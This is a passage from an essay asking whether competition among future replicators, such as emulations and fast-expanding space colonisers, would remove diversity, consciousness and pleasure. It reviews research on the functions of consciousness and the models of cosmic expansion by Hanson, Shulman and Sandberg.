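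This result supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. Kumar and colleagues defined a warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written programs, so two warriors that beat nearly all of them would count as similar even if they won in different ways. Each run also produced one champion per round and never changed the earlier ones. The experiment could therefore test whether separate contests arrive at similar winners, but not whether several types would coexist in one contest, as the RNA and the bacteria did.

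### Why bacteria haven't eaten everything

Bacteria copy themselves, live on a huge range of materials and have existed for more than three billion years, but they haven't turned the Earth into gray goo. Evolution is the longest competition we know of, and it has produced millions of species, including whales and oak trees. Some of these species can enjoy things. Anyone who expects competition to produce a single winner has to explain this diversity.

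The usual reply is that evolution may stop at a local optimum because each of its small steps has to work. A local optimum is a design that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. Our descendants are unlikely to reach that design by small improvements, though an engineer could redesign the eye from scratch.

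A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the Earth has had 10³⁰ bacteria for three billion years, each dividing once a day, and that any particular change to one letter of DNA happens once in ten billion divisions. That makes about 10⁴² divisions, so a design that needs four particular changes at once would have arisen by chance about 100 times. A design that needs five would almost certainly never have arisen unless some of the intermediate steps were useful, whereas an engineer can change thousands of letters in an afternoon.

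This is a good answer to the objection that gray goo is impossible because bacteria never managed it, but it does much less to support the homogeneity claim. Parasites, separate habitats and advantages that reverse when a type becomes common can keep competitors different even when evolution has searched well. Engineers who could reach any design would face the same payoffs as the hawks and doves, and might settle on a mixture for the same reason. There may also be many optima, in which case better designers would reach more of them.

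Engineers, however, could remove the differences between habitats, which bacteria in a flask can't do. Locusts that broke up every planet and built the same machinery from the pieces would make conditions across the galaxy more uniform, as shaking does in a flask. That would make a single winner more likely, at least until something evolved or was designed to feed on the machinery.

### A niche for music

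On balance, the experiments suggest that competition does not generally make competitors alike. It is reasonable to expect a single winner where there is only one way to survive and reproduce, and competitors are supplied with the essentials. Elsewhere, mixtures of different types often arise and can last for thousands of generations.

RNA has nothing of value to lose, and the same is probably true of bacteria. A reader of Sotala's essay made this point about Tierra, where the programs had nothing to do except reproduce. The two types of bacteria in Lenski's flask differ in the colonies they form and in how they live off a little glucose, but nobody would think this variety adds any happiness. Varied structures wouldn't add any to Bostrom's uninhabited society either.

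Having its own way of making a living wouldn't protect an agent that does something valuable if doing it slows the agent's growth. Suppose music lovers make their living by repairing old spacecraft, which locusts do badly. As long as repairers are rare, they grow 5% faster than the locusts, so locusts can't drive them out. But if a repairer appears that makes no music and so grows 1% faster than the musical ones, almost every repairer will eventually be like it. There will then be almost no music, even though there are as many ways of making a living as before.

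## Whether consciousness and pleasure are a cost that selection would remove

The spacecraft repairers lose their music because making it slows their growth. It is less clear that selection would also remove their consciousness. A repairer may have to be conscious to plan a difficult repair, or an unconscious machine may be able to plan it just as well with less energy. Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it feels like to be that being. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, which a machine might have without feeling anything.

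### Inseparable, replaceable or wasteful

Consciousness may come with any mind that models itself and the world well enough. Selection could then remove it only by removing the modelling, and a competitor that stopped modelling itself and its rivals would soon lose to them. This would be true even if consciousness had no effect of its own. A beating heart makes a sound that is no use to the animal, but selection has not produced silent hearts, because the sound comes with the pumping and takes almost no extra energy. If modelling themselves helped some machines multiply faster, and every mind that models itself is conscious, selection would spread consciousness too.

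Consciousness may instead be one of several ways to solve the same problems. Birds need feathers to fly, but bats and helicopters fly without them. If unconscious designs can do the same work as conscious ones, selection favours whichever kind is faster or uses less energy, which could be either. If they do equally well, selection favours neither, but consciousness could still gradually disappear if redesigns sometimes removed it by accident and none restored it.

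Consciousness may use resources and contribute nothing. Selection would then remove it even if it used very few resources. Suppose unconscious minds start out outnumbered a million to one by conscious minds but multiply 0.01% faster per generation. After about 276,000 generations, they would outnumber conscious minds by a million to one. That would take about 760 years if each generation lasted a day.

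Mikhalevich (2025) points out in *Consciousness at sea* that nobody yet has independent evidence that consciousness is costly, whether because it uses much energy or because it displaces some other valuable function. Biologists often infer that a costly trait must be useful, since selection would otherwise have removed it. They can't argue this way about consciousness without knowing that it is costly, but pessimists can't assume that removing it would save anything either. If it is costly, its long survival in animals suggests that it either does something useful for them or is hard to separate from something that does. The pessimists' best case is therefore that machines, unlike animals, could do without consciousness.

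Some philosophers imagine a "zombie" that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, reply that natural selection acts only on what a mind does, so it can't select for or against a feeling that makes no difference to behaviour. If feeling has a function of its own, a creature without it would sooner or later behave differently. But the pessimists' argument doesn't require zombies, only that most behaviour doesn't require consciousness, a view *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* calls conscious inessentialism, and that some unconscious way of producing the behaviour uses fewer resources.

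### What feeling does for an animal

Many researchers agree that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible, but they disagree about how. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg connect consciousness with an open-ended kind of learning, in which an animal links new combinations of sights, sounds and actions to good or bad results. According to Fitch and colleagues, Jablonka and Ginsburg find this ability in all vertebrates, some arthropods, and the group that includes octopuses, and think it evolved several times.

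Experiments on people suggest that even simpler learning may depend on awareness. Skora and colleagues concluded from their tests that people can't learn from rewards how to respond to a particular shape without being aware of it. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) take this as good evidence that rewards must be felt to guide complex behaviour. It is good evidence about how human brains are organised, but simple computer programs also learn from rewards, and Moncoucy and colleagues don't think those programs feel anything.

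The reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove doesn't need pain, because the hand moves before the burning starts to hurt. Pain seems to matter afterwards, when the person learns to avoid the stove. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can sense where an injury is but don't care about it, and they don't try to protect themselves even from lasting damage. This suggests that the badness of pain helps motivate people to protect themselves. It is weaker evidence that consciousness in general is useful, because these patients are conscious and feel the injury.

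Moncoucy and colleagues think that feelings evolved as a stand-in for fitness. No animal can measure its own fitness, so it relies on feelings such as thirst, disgust and the pleasure of sweetness. Once animals had such feelings, they began to seek them for their own sake, sometimes in ways that endangered their survival, as people do when they eat too much sugar or jump off cliffs with a parachute. If this theory is right, experience evolved because it was useful, but it might not last. A replicator that could count its copies and measure its resources would have less need for feelings, and they would be a handicap because it might start to seek them for their own sake.

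Another family of theories connects consciousness with sharing information across the brain. In the global workspace theory, many unconscious processes compete, and the winner's content becomes available to all the others. Researchers can study this in animals that can't describe what they see. They train a monkey to hold down a button while it sees a face, then show a face to one eye and a house to the other. The monkey alternately presses and releases the button, just as people shown the same images report seeing the face and then the house. Similar brain activity accompanies the switches in both species.

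Such experiments help show which information is shared with the rest of the brain. But Mikhalevich objects that they don't show whether feeling causes the sharing or only accompanies it. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that feeling may come first and cause the sharing. If feeling only accompanies it, a machine might be able to share information in some other way without feeling anything.

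Feelings may also help animals choose between needs. An animal that is hungry, cold and in danger has to weigh these against one another, and pleasantness and unpleasantness could give it a common scale. Rats will put up with cold to reach tastier food. Hermit crabs respond flexibly to circumstances when deciding whether to leave a shell or fight for a better one. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch contrast the crabs with a nematode worm that also makes trade-offs, but so rigidly that Brown and Birch see no need to suppose it feels anything.

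However, a common currency need not be felt. The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes two accounts of valence. On the first, valence is a felt quality, so any mind that uses it to make choices is conscious. On the second, valence represents how good or bad something is and can guide choices unconsciously. Mikhalevich argues that if the second account is right, evolution may have selected for valence and produced consciousness only as a by-product. Future competition could then preserve a system for comparing options without preserving conscious experience.

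### Telling a real snake from an imagined one

*Consciousness, natural and artificial* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2025) argues that consciousness gives thinking animals an advantage because they think with the same brain that they react with. An animal that deliberates imagines the results of its possible actions several steps ahead, then takes the action with the best result. Imagining a snake uses some of the same parts of the brain as seeing one, and these parts can set off fear or recoil before slower reasoning begins. Without some safeguard, the animal could exhaust or injure itself just by thinking.

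Their safeguard is a switch, c, which the reasoning part of the mind controls. If s is the state of the animal's body, then when it imagines a threat:

c on: s stays the same

c off: s changes to s′, a body that is flinching or full of adrenaline

The animal can also represent how the switch is set, so it knows whether what it perceives is happening now or is imaginary. Sritriratanarak and Garcia identify consciousness with this awareness. A machine without automatic reactions has nothing to switch off, so they conclude that people could build conscious machines but would gain nothing by it. They also conclude that an AI could reach any level of intelligence without consciousness.

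Sritriratanarak and Garcia argue convincingly that a thinking animal must tell imagination from perception. They give much less reason to believe that the switch feels like anything, since ordinary software can also mark data as real or simulated. If they are right, whether competition would remove consciousness depends on where minds come from. An upload would inherit the brain's reactions along with the switch, and removing a single yes-or-no value would save almost nothing. The upload would probably lose consciousness only if someone redesigned it to have no such reactions. An AI built from scratch might never have been conscious.

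### Skill without awareness

In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet respond correctly to things there. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey found that a monkey named Helen could still use her eyes to guide fairly sophisticated behaviour after surgeons had removed her visual cortex. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) treats blindsight as a model of how most animals perceive. He thinks felt experience came late in evolution, long after brains had begun to share information widely among their parts.

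Blindsight shows that a brain can do a good deal of visual work without visual experience, but not that it could do everything without experience. Human patients are still conscious in other ways, and Helen couldn't tell anyone what she experienced. Humphrey thinks that feeling is useful because it makes experiences matter to the animal that has them.

Memory provides similar evidence. People with damage to the hippocampus and surrounding areas may be unable to remember new events, but they can still learn new physical skills. Practice also makes healthy people less aware of what they are doing. Learner drivers attend to every movement, but once experienced they can drive home and remember little of the journey.

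In humans, consciousness seems to go with slow, attentive work on unfamiliar problems. The philosopher Susan Schneider suggests in *Artificial You* (2019) that a superintelligence might need little or no consciousness, because it might already have expert skill in every field. One reply is that rivals would keep setting it new problems, as Carlsmith expects. That would help to preserve consciousness only if unfamiliar problems require it in every kind of mind, and the evidence that they do comes from human brains.

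Knowing whether today's AI systems are conscious could settle much of this question. In 2023, a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Moncoucy and colleagues think it improbable that language models feel anything, because they register information without caring about it. If that is right, a great deal of intelligence is possible without experience. But these judgments depend on disputed theories, and a model trained on human writing might talk about its feelings whether or not it had any.

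The theories also disagree about whether experience would survive a move to computers. Functionalists think that consciousness consists in running the right kind of algorithm, so a faithful software copy of a brain would be conscious. Others think consciousness depends on what a system is physically made of. As Gómez-Emilsson notes, this seems to allow two machines to do the same calculations in the same way while only one feels anything. On that view, uploading could end experience in a single step, even if experience had been useful to every animal that had it.

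In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce argues that digital computers are still not conscious and that consciousness is fundamental to the success of living minds. His theory is that quantum effects bind the parts of an experience together. These effects might also let brains solve some problems with less energy. If so, competitors would have a reason to keep consciousness and perhaps to develop more of it. Gómez-Emilsson takes the theory seriously because it makes testable predictions, but he admits that it looks extremely unlikely, since the brain seems too warm for such effects to last.

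### Would the best workers enjoy their work?

Competitors might be conscious but not happy. Bostrom considers an economy in which investors own emulations and choose whatever kind makes the most money. He starts with worldwide surveys of people today, who rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and their recent moods at about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. These ratings might suggest that a fairly cheerful mind works well.

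But an emulation's owner could change its mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. The owner would choose the most productive mood, which may not be the one that suited hunter-gatherers. Bostrom also suggests that people may be more cheerful than their work requires. Cheerfulness may have made people more popular because it was a sign that they were healthy and well liked. If employers could check a worker's abilities in other ways, they might prefer an anxious worker who made few mistakes to a happy one who had many ideas.

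In Bostrom's worst case, a worker is on a steep treadmill, and its next break, over 49 years away, will also be its death. In his best case, joyful eagerness is the most productive mood, and the workers live in virtual palaces that cost almost nothing to run. Gómez-Emilsson gives some support to the best case by noting that happy people tend to be more motivated and productive. But this evidence comes from human brains in human jobs, and the correlation may exist partly because success makes people happy. Bostrom is right to leave the question open. He also thinks pleasure and pain might both disappear, because an advanced agent could be motivated by explicitly calculating how good each outcome is.

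### Why motivation needs differences

To choose between food and fire, a mind has to rank one above the other. It needn't enjoy either, or suffer from either. Researchers who train software by reinforcement give it a numerical reward at each step, and it learns to make the total as large as possible. Suppose an agent always runs for T steps, and someone adds the same amount c to every reward:

new total = old total + cT

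The extra amount is the same for every plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best. If one plan for a ten-hour shift scores −30 and another −10, the agent chooses the second. After an increase of 5 an hour, the plans score 20 and 40, and the agent still chooses the second. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses this result, which Tomasik published in 2014, and the question it raises of what makes pleasure different from pain.

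The level of pleasure or pain can matter if the agent controls how long it runs. At −1 an hour, a ten-hour life scores −10 and a one-hour life −1, so an agent that could switch itself off would do so early. At +1 an hour, it would prefer to keep going. Selection would favour agents that kept going, but removing the off switch, or making the thought of using it terrifying, would keep them going as well as making them happier would.

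A higher number may also fail to make anyone feel better. The computer scientist Len Schubert imagined trying to build a robot that learns only from pleasure. It would try to get injured if it enjoyed looking after an injured leg, and it would look for danger if it enjoyed escaping injury. Its designers could instead raise the value of every feeling until none was negative, but if the injured robot still screamed and begged for help as before, it would be hard to believe its pain was gone. For a functionalist, a change from suffering to happiness must involve some change in how the mind works. The arithmetic shows that motivation doesn't require a negative number, but it doesn't prove that every task could be pleasant.

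The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that emotions use energy, so the body should save them for unusual events and stay neutral the rest of the time. Suppose a single set of nerve cells fires 50 times a second in a neutral mood, 100 times in pleasure and not at all in pain. Over 100 seconds, of which 90 are neutral, 5 pleasant and 5 painful, it fires 5,000 times. Now suppose there are separate systems for pleasure and pain, each firing 50 times a second when needed and otherwise not at all. Over the same period, they fire 500 times in total. This could explain why brains have separate systems and why most moments are neither wonderful nor awful. The argument wouldn't apply to a computer that stores each reward as a 64-bit number, since a large positive number takes up as much space as zero.

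Learning might still favour pain. In early experiments, rats that received only punishments learned to choose between two options faster than rats that received only rewards. One explanation is that punishment carried more information. An animal that learns one option is wrong knows the other is right, whereas a reward might follow a lucky guess. A human study with four categories, where "wrong" still leaves three possibilities, found no difference between positive and negative feedback. This suggests that the advantage came from the information, which a designer might be able to provide without causing pain. But bees reportedly learn faster from rewards and punishments together than from rewards alone.

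### Choosing happier children

People differ in their usual mood, partly because of their genes, so Pearce forecasts that parents will choose genes for happier children. They would first choose among embryos and later edit genes. Over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, this would raise people's usual mood. Pearce also expects people to edit their own genes, and thinks they could eventually make unpleasant experience physically impossible.

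Genes can affect suffering. Some mutations in a gene called SCN9A leave people unable to feel pain, while other versions raise or lower their sensitivity to it. But pain and ability can be linked. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that someone who wanted the same improvement in learning could also add a low-pain version of SCN9A. Nobody knows how often such combinations would work without side effects.

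Pearce's prediction also assumes that parents will put happiness first, or that happy children will do better than unhappy ones. If anxious children got better exam results, parents in a very competitive society might choose anxiety for fear that other parents would. Even if he is right about families, this kind of selection would take many human generations, and digital minds could go through as many generations in weeks. His forecast is more plausible for a society that has already limited competition from faster replicators.

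### Pleasure and pain per joule

The researcher Carl Shulman asked in 2012 whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. He imagined hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible, which he called hedonium, and hardware built to produce as much pain as possible, which he called dolorium. If H is the number of units of pleasure that the best possible hardware produces per joule, and D is the number of units of pain, he would expect by default that

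H = D

In humans, the worst pains feel stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributed this to our evolutionary past. A deadly injury could end an animal's chances of reproducing, while one act of sex added only a little to them, so natural selection favoured making the pain of injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. Designed minds needn't have the same imbalance.

Knutsson (2017) replies that the equation H = D means little until someone defines the units. He compares it to asking whether a joule produces more fear or more pride. One could count the smallest differences that a mind can notice, but a machine might register a huge number of these without feeling anything very intense. He also distinguishes efficiency from intensity, and notes that hardware for pain might be easier to design than hardware for pleasure even if both used the same energy. These are strong objections to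 treating H = D as a result, but Shulman offered it only as a default expectation.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* adds that competition might recreate the imbalance between suffering and pleasure. If intense suffering helped animals survive competition, it might also help future minds survive it. This concern is reasonable where one mistake can destroy an agent, but less serious for a mind with many backups, which would lose little if one copy were destroyed.

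Under competition, nobody would build hedonium or dolorium, because neither does useful work, but the energy a worker needs for its motivation would matter. Suppose motivation takes 2% of a worker's energy, and motivating it by pleasure takes 10% more energy than motivating it by pain. A happy worker would then need 0.2% more energy overall. If this slowed growth by 0.2% per generation, suffering workers could go from one in a million to outnumbering happy ones by a million to one in about 13,800 generations. If the two kinds of motivation needed the same energy and worked equally well, selection would not act against pleasure.

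### What would change a reasonable person's mind

The evidence from animals best fits the view that consciousness is one of several ways to do useful work. It seems to help animals learn and choose, but no experiment shows that only a conscious mind could do as much. The case that consciousness is inseparable from intelligence would be stronger if consciousness kept turning up in flexible minds with very different origins. Birds are a promising example because they have no neocortex, the layered tissue that many theories focus on, yet activity in one region of their brains matches what they report perceiving. Engineers could get stronger evidence from machines by removing the features that theories connect with consciousness, one at a time, and testing whether a system could still handle unfamiliar problems. If it repeatedly failed and no substitute for the missing features worked, unconscious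 competitors would look less likely to win.

If the system did just as well without those features, the case that advanced minds could do without consciousness would be much stronger. It would also be stronger if a blindsighted animal coped with new situations as well as a sighted one, or if people in an experiment learned from rewards without any awareness of what had earned them. To show that consciousness takes extra energy, researchers would also have to compare how much energy a system needs to do the same task equally well with and without it. This is hard to do in people, because awareness usually brings extra attention and memory, which may themselves use energy.

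All these tests require some way to tell whether a mind is conscious. Mikhalevich describes this difficulty as circular, because biologists need to know which animals are conscious to learn what consciousness does, and knowing what it does would help them identify those animals. Scientists faced a similar problem when they had neither a good thermometer nor a clear idea of temperature, and they improved the two together. What consciousness does may also differ between kinds of consciousness, as LeDoux (2025) argues in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*.

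Some of the uncertainty about pleasure may be easier to reduce. Researchers could give two artificial learners the same information, one as rewards and the other as penalties, and compare how fast they learn and how much energy they use. The researchers would still need a theory that connects such signals with feelings. If capable minds work equally well in a good mood or a bad one, selection would favor neither, so whoever designed them first could choose the mood, and exact copying could preserve that choice for a very long time.

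## Whether the fastest expanders would take almost everything in space

Designers who gave their machines a good mood would gain little if someone else's machines reached every star first. Writers have modelled the contest between fast and slow agents most precisely for space, because the speed of light, the kinetic energy of probes and the expansion of the universe limit every agent there, whatever it values.

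### Seeds and oases

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pictured space as a desert with occasional oases, such as stars. A seed, which is any craft able to start a colony, lands at an oasis and uses what it finds there to grow. The colony then launches its own seeds towards oases further out. Hanson assumed that technology had stopped improving, and that colonies had different preferences and passed them on. He also assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever landed first kept it.

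One generation, from landing to landing, lasts

T = s + δ + x/v

Here s is the time a colony grows before it launches, δ (delta) is the time a seed takes to stop at its destination, x is the distance it travels and v is its speed. The number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has gathered after paying for its launching equipment, C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. At the very front of the expansion, where every oasis ahead is still empty, the winning strategy has the largest average speed, x/T, for which G is at least 1.

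Suppose that each colony at the front had two surviving seeds. Some colonies could launch sooner or aim further and still replace themselves, even though they would lose more seeds. They would reach the next oases first and occupy them. This would continue until, on average, only one of the seeds that each colony at the front launched survived to found another.

For example, suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that half of those still in flight fail every 10 light-years, and that stopping takes no time. A colony might have these options:

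| Time at the oasis | Seeds it can afford | Distance at which one survives | Flight time | Average speed (light = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 32 | 50 light-years | 100 years | 0.25 |
| 150 years | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 200 years | 0.286 |
| 400 years | 4,096 | 120 light-years | 240 years | 0.19 |

A colony does best to leave after 150 years. If it leaves earlier, it can make only a short hop, and if it stays for 400 years, it gains little because its growth has slowed. A colony that followed this schedule but spent an extra 15 years per generation on music would advance at 27.4% of the speed of light. After a million years, its descendants would be almost 12,000 light-years behind the front.

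Settlers at the front use up the resources they find because they never come back to them. They would also put many more resources into each seed to make it tougher. In the example, a seed that failed half as often per light-year would cut the number needed from 1,024 to 32, so it would be worth using up to 32 times the resources to build each one. By the same reasoning, Hanson calculated that a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

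Most colonists eventually fall behind through bad luck. Hanson described what they would do with a second equation:

U = the largest achievable value of G × Q × U′

U is the value to a colonist of landing at a given place and time, Q is the chance that a seed finds its target empty, and U′ is the value of landing on that target. Colonists who fall behind still have the preferences of ancestors who raced, so they hurry to catch up and have no patience for slow projects. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

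The first wave of colonists could leave a good deal behind, because a star's mass and most of its light may take too long to exploit for anyone in a hurry. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that nothing intercepted even 1% of any star's light. But if the first wave leaves so much, slower colonists with other values could follow and use it. A wave at 79% of the first one's speed would still cover about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson called these slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis.

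### Those who stay put

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), an essay about life a million years from now. He gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. In his scenario, frontier colonists would have few luxuries, and their lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals and most people in history. He thought they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness". On this view, the fastest settlers could take everything without eliminating everything of moral value.

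A burnt-out desert behind the frontier is also less likely than the wildfire comparison suggests, because a colony doesn't have to turn quite everything into seeds. If a few colonists give up the race and stay, they can develop their oasis and then resettle abandoned ones nearby. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, because doing so takes so few resources. Hanson also assumed that even a moderately developed oasis would take far fewer resources to defend than to conquer. What a region was like long afterwards would then depend on which settlers the racers happened to leave there, so a few music lovers left at each star could eventually fill a galaxy with music.

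Those music lovers would have to travel with the fastest expanders or descend from them, so beings with good values need some way to keep up with the expanding front.

### A hundredth of a light-year

Carl Shulman argued in 2012, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that a civilisation that wants to create happy lives could keep up almost perfectly with one that wants only to expand. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, so they expand at close to full speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating happy lives.

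Their probes have to carry instructions for doing this. But any probe already needs an AI, star maps and an enormous technical library, so the extra instructions might increase its stored data by only a billionth. They could be as short as an order to obey later messages. Data storage may also be a tiny part of the probe's mass, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. The uneven spacing of stars or a few meteorite impacts would make far more difference.

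If the supply of galaxies were endless, even a lag of one trillionth would eventually leave the Eudaimonians surrounded, because after a trillion trillion light-years the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead. But the universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster. Beyond a certain distance, no probe can ever reach them, so expansion ends long before the lag becomes that large. The Eudaimonians' instructions should also survive the journey, since digital probes can correct copying errors.

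Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources too. Locusts behind the front might turn whole solar systems into rockets for a one in ten trillion chance of catching up, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes so that they could send the front slightly better advice. If such projects noticeably increased speed, the Eudaimonians would copy them early on, because they would gain more galaxies than they burnt. But extra speed gains fewer galaxies as the reachable ones fill up. The Eudaimonians would not burn the last galaxy if they wanted to use it, and they could cut back well before then.

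Hanson agreed in the comments that civilisations that control much of the early frontier can control much of whatever remains unburnt, but he said they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else. They can use an oasis only when it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He wrote that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is reasonable, but humans would have to decide before launch, when they might prefer to spend the money on themselves.

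Shulman's figure of one trillionth covers only the burden of carrying good values. It leaves out the resources the Eudaimonians would have to burn to match a rival that burns everything, and it doesn't show whether they could keep what they won.

### Many short hops or a few long ones

According to Hanson's essay, an evolutionary argument about space requires enough variety in what colonists want, enough stability in those wants across generations, and enough generations. He assumed that no seed could reliably and quickly cross a million light-years without stopping, so the fastest way to travel far would be to stop often. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 10 light-years would take 10,000 generations. If one type multiplied 1% faster than another in each generation, its odds would improve by a factor of about 10⁴³ over those 10,000 generations.

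In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) considered much longer jumps. He and Stuart Armstrong had already worked out how probes could be launched to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. Each probe would then build others to settle the stars around it. Over these two generations, the same 1% advantage would change the odds by only 2%.

A few extra stops could help, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. Armstrong calculated that a probe launched at half the speed of light would travel 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. But even a dozen stops would improve the faster type's odds by only about 13%.

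Long jumps allow so few generations that competition would have little chance to turn ordinary agents into partial locusts and then into full ones. They protect good values much less against locusts that existed at launch, which could still gain an advantage by travelling faster. Over the 2.5 million light-years to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, a probe at 0.999 of the speed of light would arrive almost 23,000 years before one at 0.99.

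*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the missing generations might return. A probe could gather matter as it flew, copy itself on the way, and carry a whole society that kept improving its engines. To use stationary matter, it would have to accelerate some of it to its own speed and throw the rest backwards, where later arrivals would find it hard to use. The essay concludes that individual colonisers would burn a large share, perhaps most, of all reachable resources as rocket fuel.

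A commenter replied that bringing matter up to the probe's speed would take enough energy to slow the probe down. The author answered that probes could average more than 90% of the speed of light by rarely stopping for fuel, and would compete to make the fewest stops. If that is right, this competition would again favour long jumps, and selection would have fewer generations to act on.

### The price of a little more speed

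The energy that it takes to get a probe of mass m up to speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. As v approaches c, γ (gamma) grows without limit. The table gives the energy as the mass of matter that someone would have to convert entirely into energy for each kilogram of probe.

| Speed (light = 1) | γ | Matter converted per kilogram | Time to cross a million light-years |
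|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 kg | 1,111,000 years |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 6.1 kg | 1,010,100 years |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 21.4 kg | 1,001,000 years |
| 0.9999 | 70.7 | 69.7 kg | 1,000,100 years |

On a trip of a million light-years, going from 0.99 to 0.999 of the speed of light takes three and a half times as much energy and saves about 9,100 years. Going to 0.9999 more than triples the energy again and saves about 900 years. Using still more energy could save at most about another 100 years.

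Braking makes the difference larger. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe that carries its own fuel for stopping must set out with 14 times the mass of its cargo to travel at 0.99 of the speed of light, and 45 times to travel at 0.999. Including the extra launch energy, each kilogram delivered at the higher speed takes about 11 times as much energy. Dust and heat also limit speed. Sandberg calculated that the thin gas between stars would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 0.997 of the speed of light, although a thin rod could go faster.

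Carlsmith's locust, which burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, is hard to fit into these figures. A probe travelling at more than 0.9901 of the speed of light can't go 1% faster without exceeding the speed of light. A probe at 0.99 can barely do so, by reaching 0.9999, and needs about 64 kilograms of extra fuel per kilogram of probe. Burning a galaxy for this would make sense only if the probes themselves weighed a sizeable fraction of a galaxy, or if there was no efficient way to use matter to accelerate them.

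Sandberg calculated that one solar system's mass, used entirely for probes and their launch energy, could send over 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. He concluded that powering a very fast expansion would use a very small part of the resources within its reach. This supports Shulman, because the Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' speed and still have nearly all of those resources left. The conclusion depends on converting matter perfectly into energy, which nobody knows how to do. Sandberg also noted that heavier shielding lets a probe survive more dust, so racers could in principle keep building larger probes until some other limit stopped them.

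Speed is not always the best use of early resources either. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a target 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of a solar system's resources, leaves at once at 0.83 of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The second could reach only 0.55 if it left at once, so it first collects resources from nearby stars, then travels faster and arrives after 214 years. It wins if it spends between about 7 and 40 years collecting. The first group could have kept its lead by collecting resources too.

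Racers can also wait for better technology without necessarily falling behind. Over a billion light-years, an increase in speed of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. An increase of one part in a million would make up for a thousand years, which people could also spend working out what they wanted from the universe. But Sandberg warned that a weaker group might launch early and in secret. If both groups had the same technology and could see each other's plans, the one with more resources could send faster probes to every target. The resources each group started with would then decide the race, even if both groups had the same values.

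### When more spending always helps

Sandberg identified one kind of race that could use up any amount of resources. Once every probe travels at the highest possible speed, a group can improve its chances only by sending more probes, like someone buying extra lottery tickets.

Suppose that two civilisations own one galaxy each and compete for a third by burning resources from their own. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total burned. If both want to use galaxies, each does best to burn a quarter of its own, and they end up with an average of 1.25 galaxies each. A treaty to burn nothing and share the third galaxy would have given them 1.5 each.

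Now suppose that one of them is a locust and burns its whole galaxy. If the other burns an amount b, measured in galaxies, it can expect to finish with

(1 − b) + b / (1 + b)

This is highest when b is zero, so the music lovers keep their galaxy and let the locust have the third one, which it burns to win the fourth, and so on. After a hundred rounds, the locust has burnt a hundred galaxies and the music lovers still have one. They would do better to fight early if they could see that winning the third galaxy would lead to winning all the others, but then they would have to burn a large part of what they wanted to enjoy.

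The example assumes that extra probes always improve the odds. If a hundred probes are almost certain to deliver at least one survivor, and rivals' probes arrive months or years apart, one more barely improves the odds. Extra probes help more where probes often fail or rivals arrive almost together.

### Can anyone hold a galaxy?

In all these models, winning a place is worthwhile only if the winner can keep it. Hanson assumed in his essay that winners could, and Sandberg assumed that nobody could take resources someone else had claimed. Sandberg argued that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its own system rather than surrender it, so an invader would spend resources and gain none. That threat should deter a paperclip maximiser, but it might not deter a locust that enjoys seeing resources burn. Carrying it out would also destroy the home of anyone living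 in the system.

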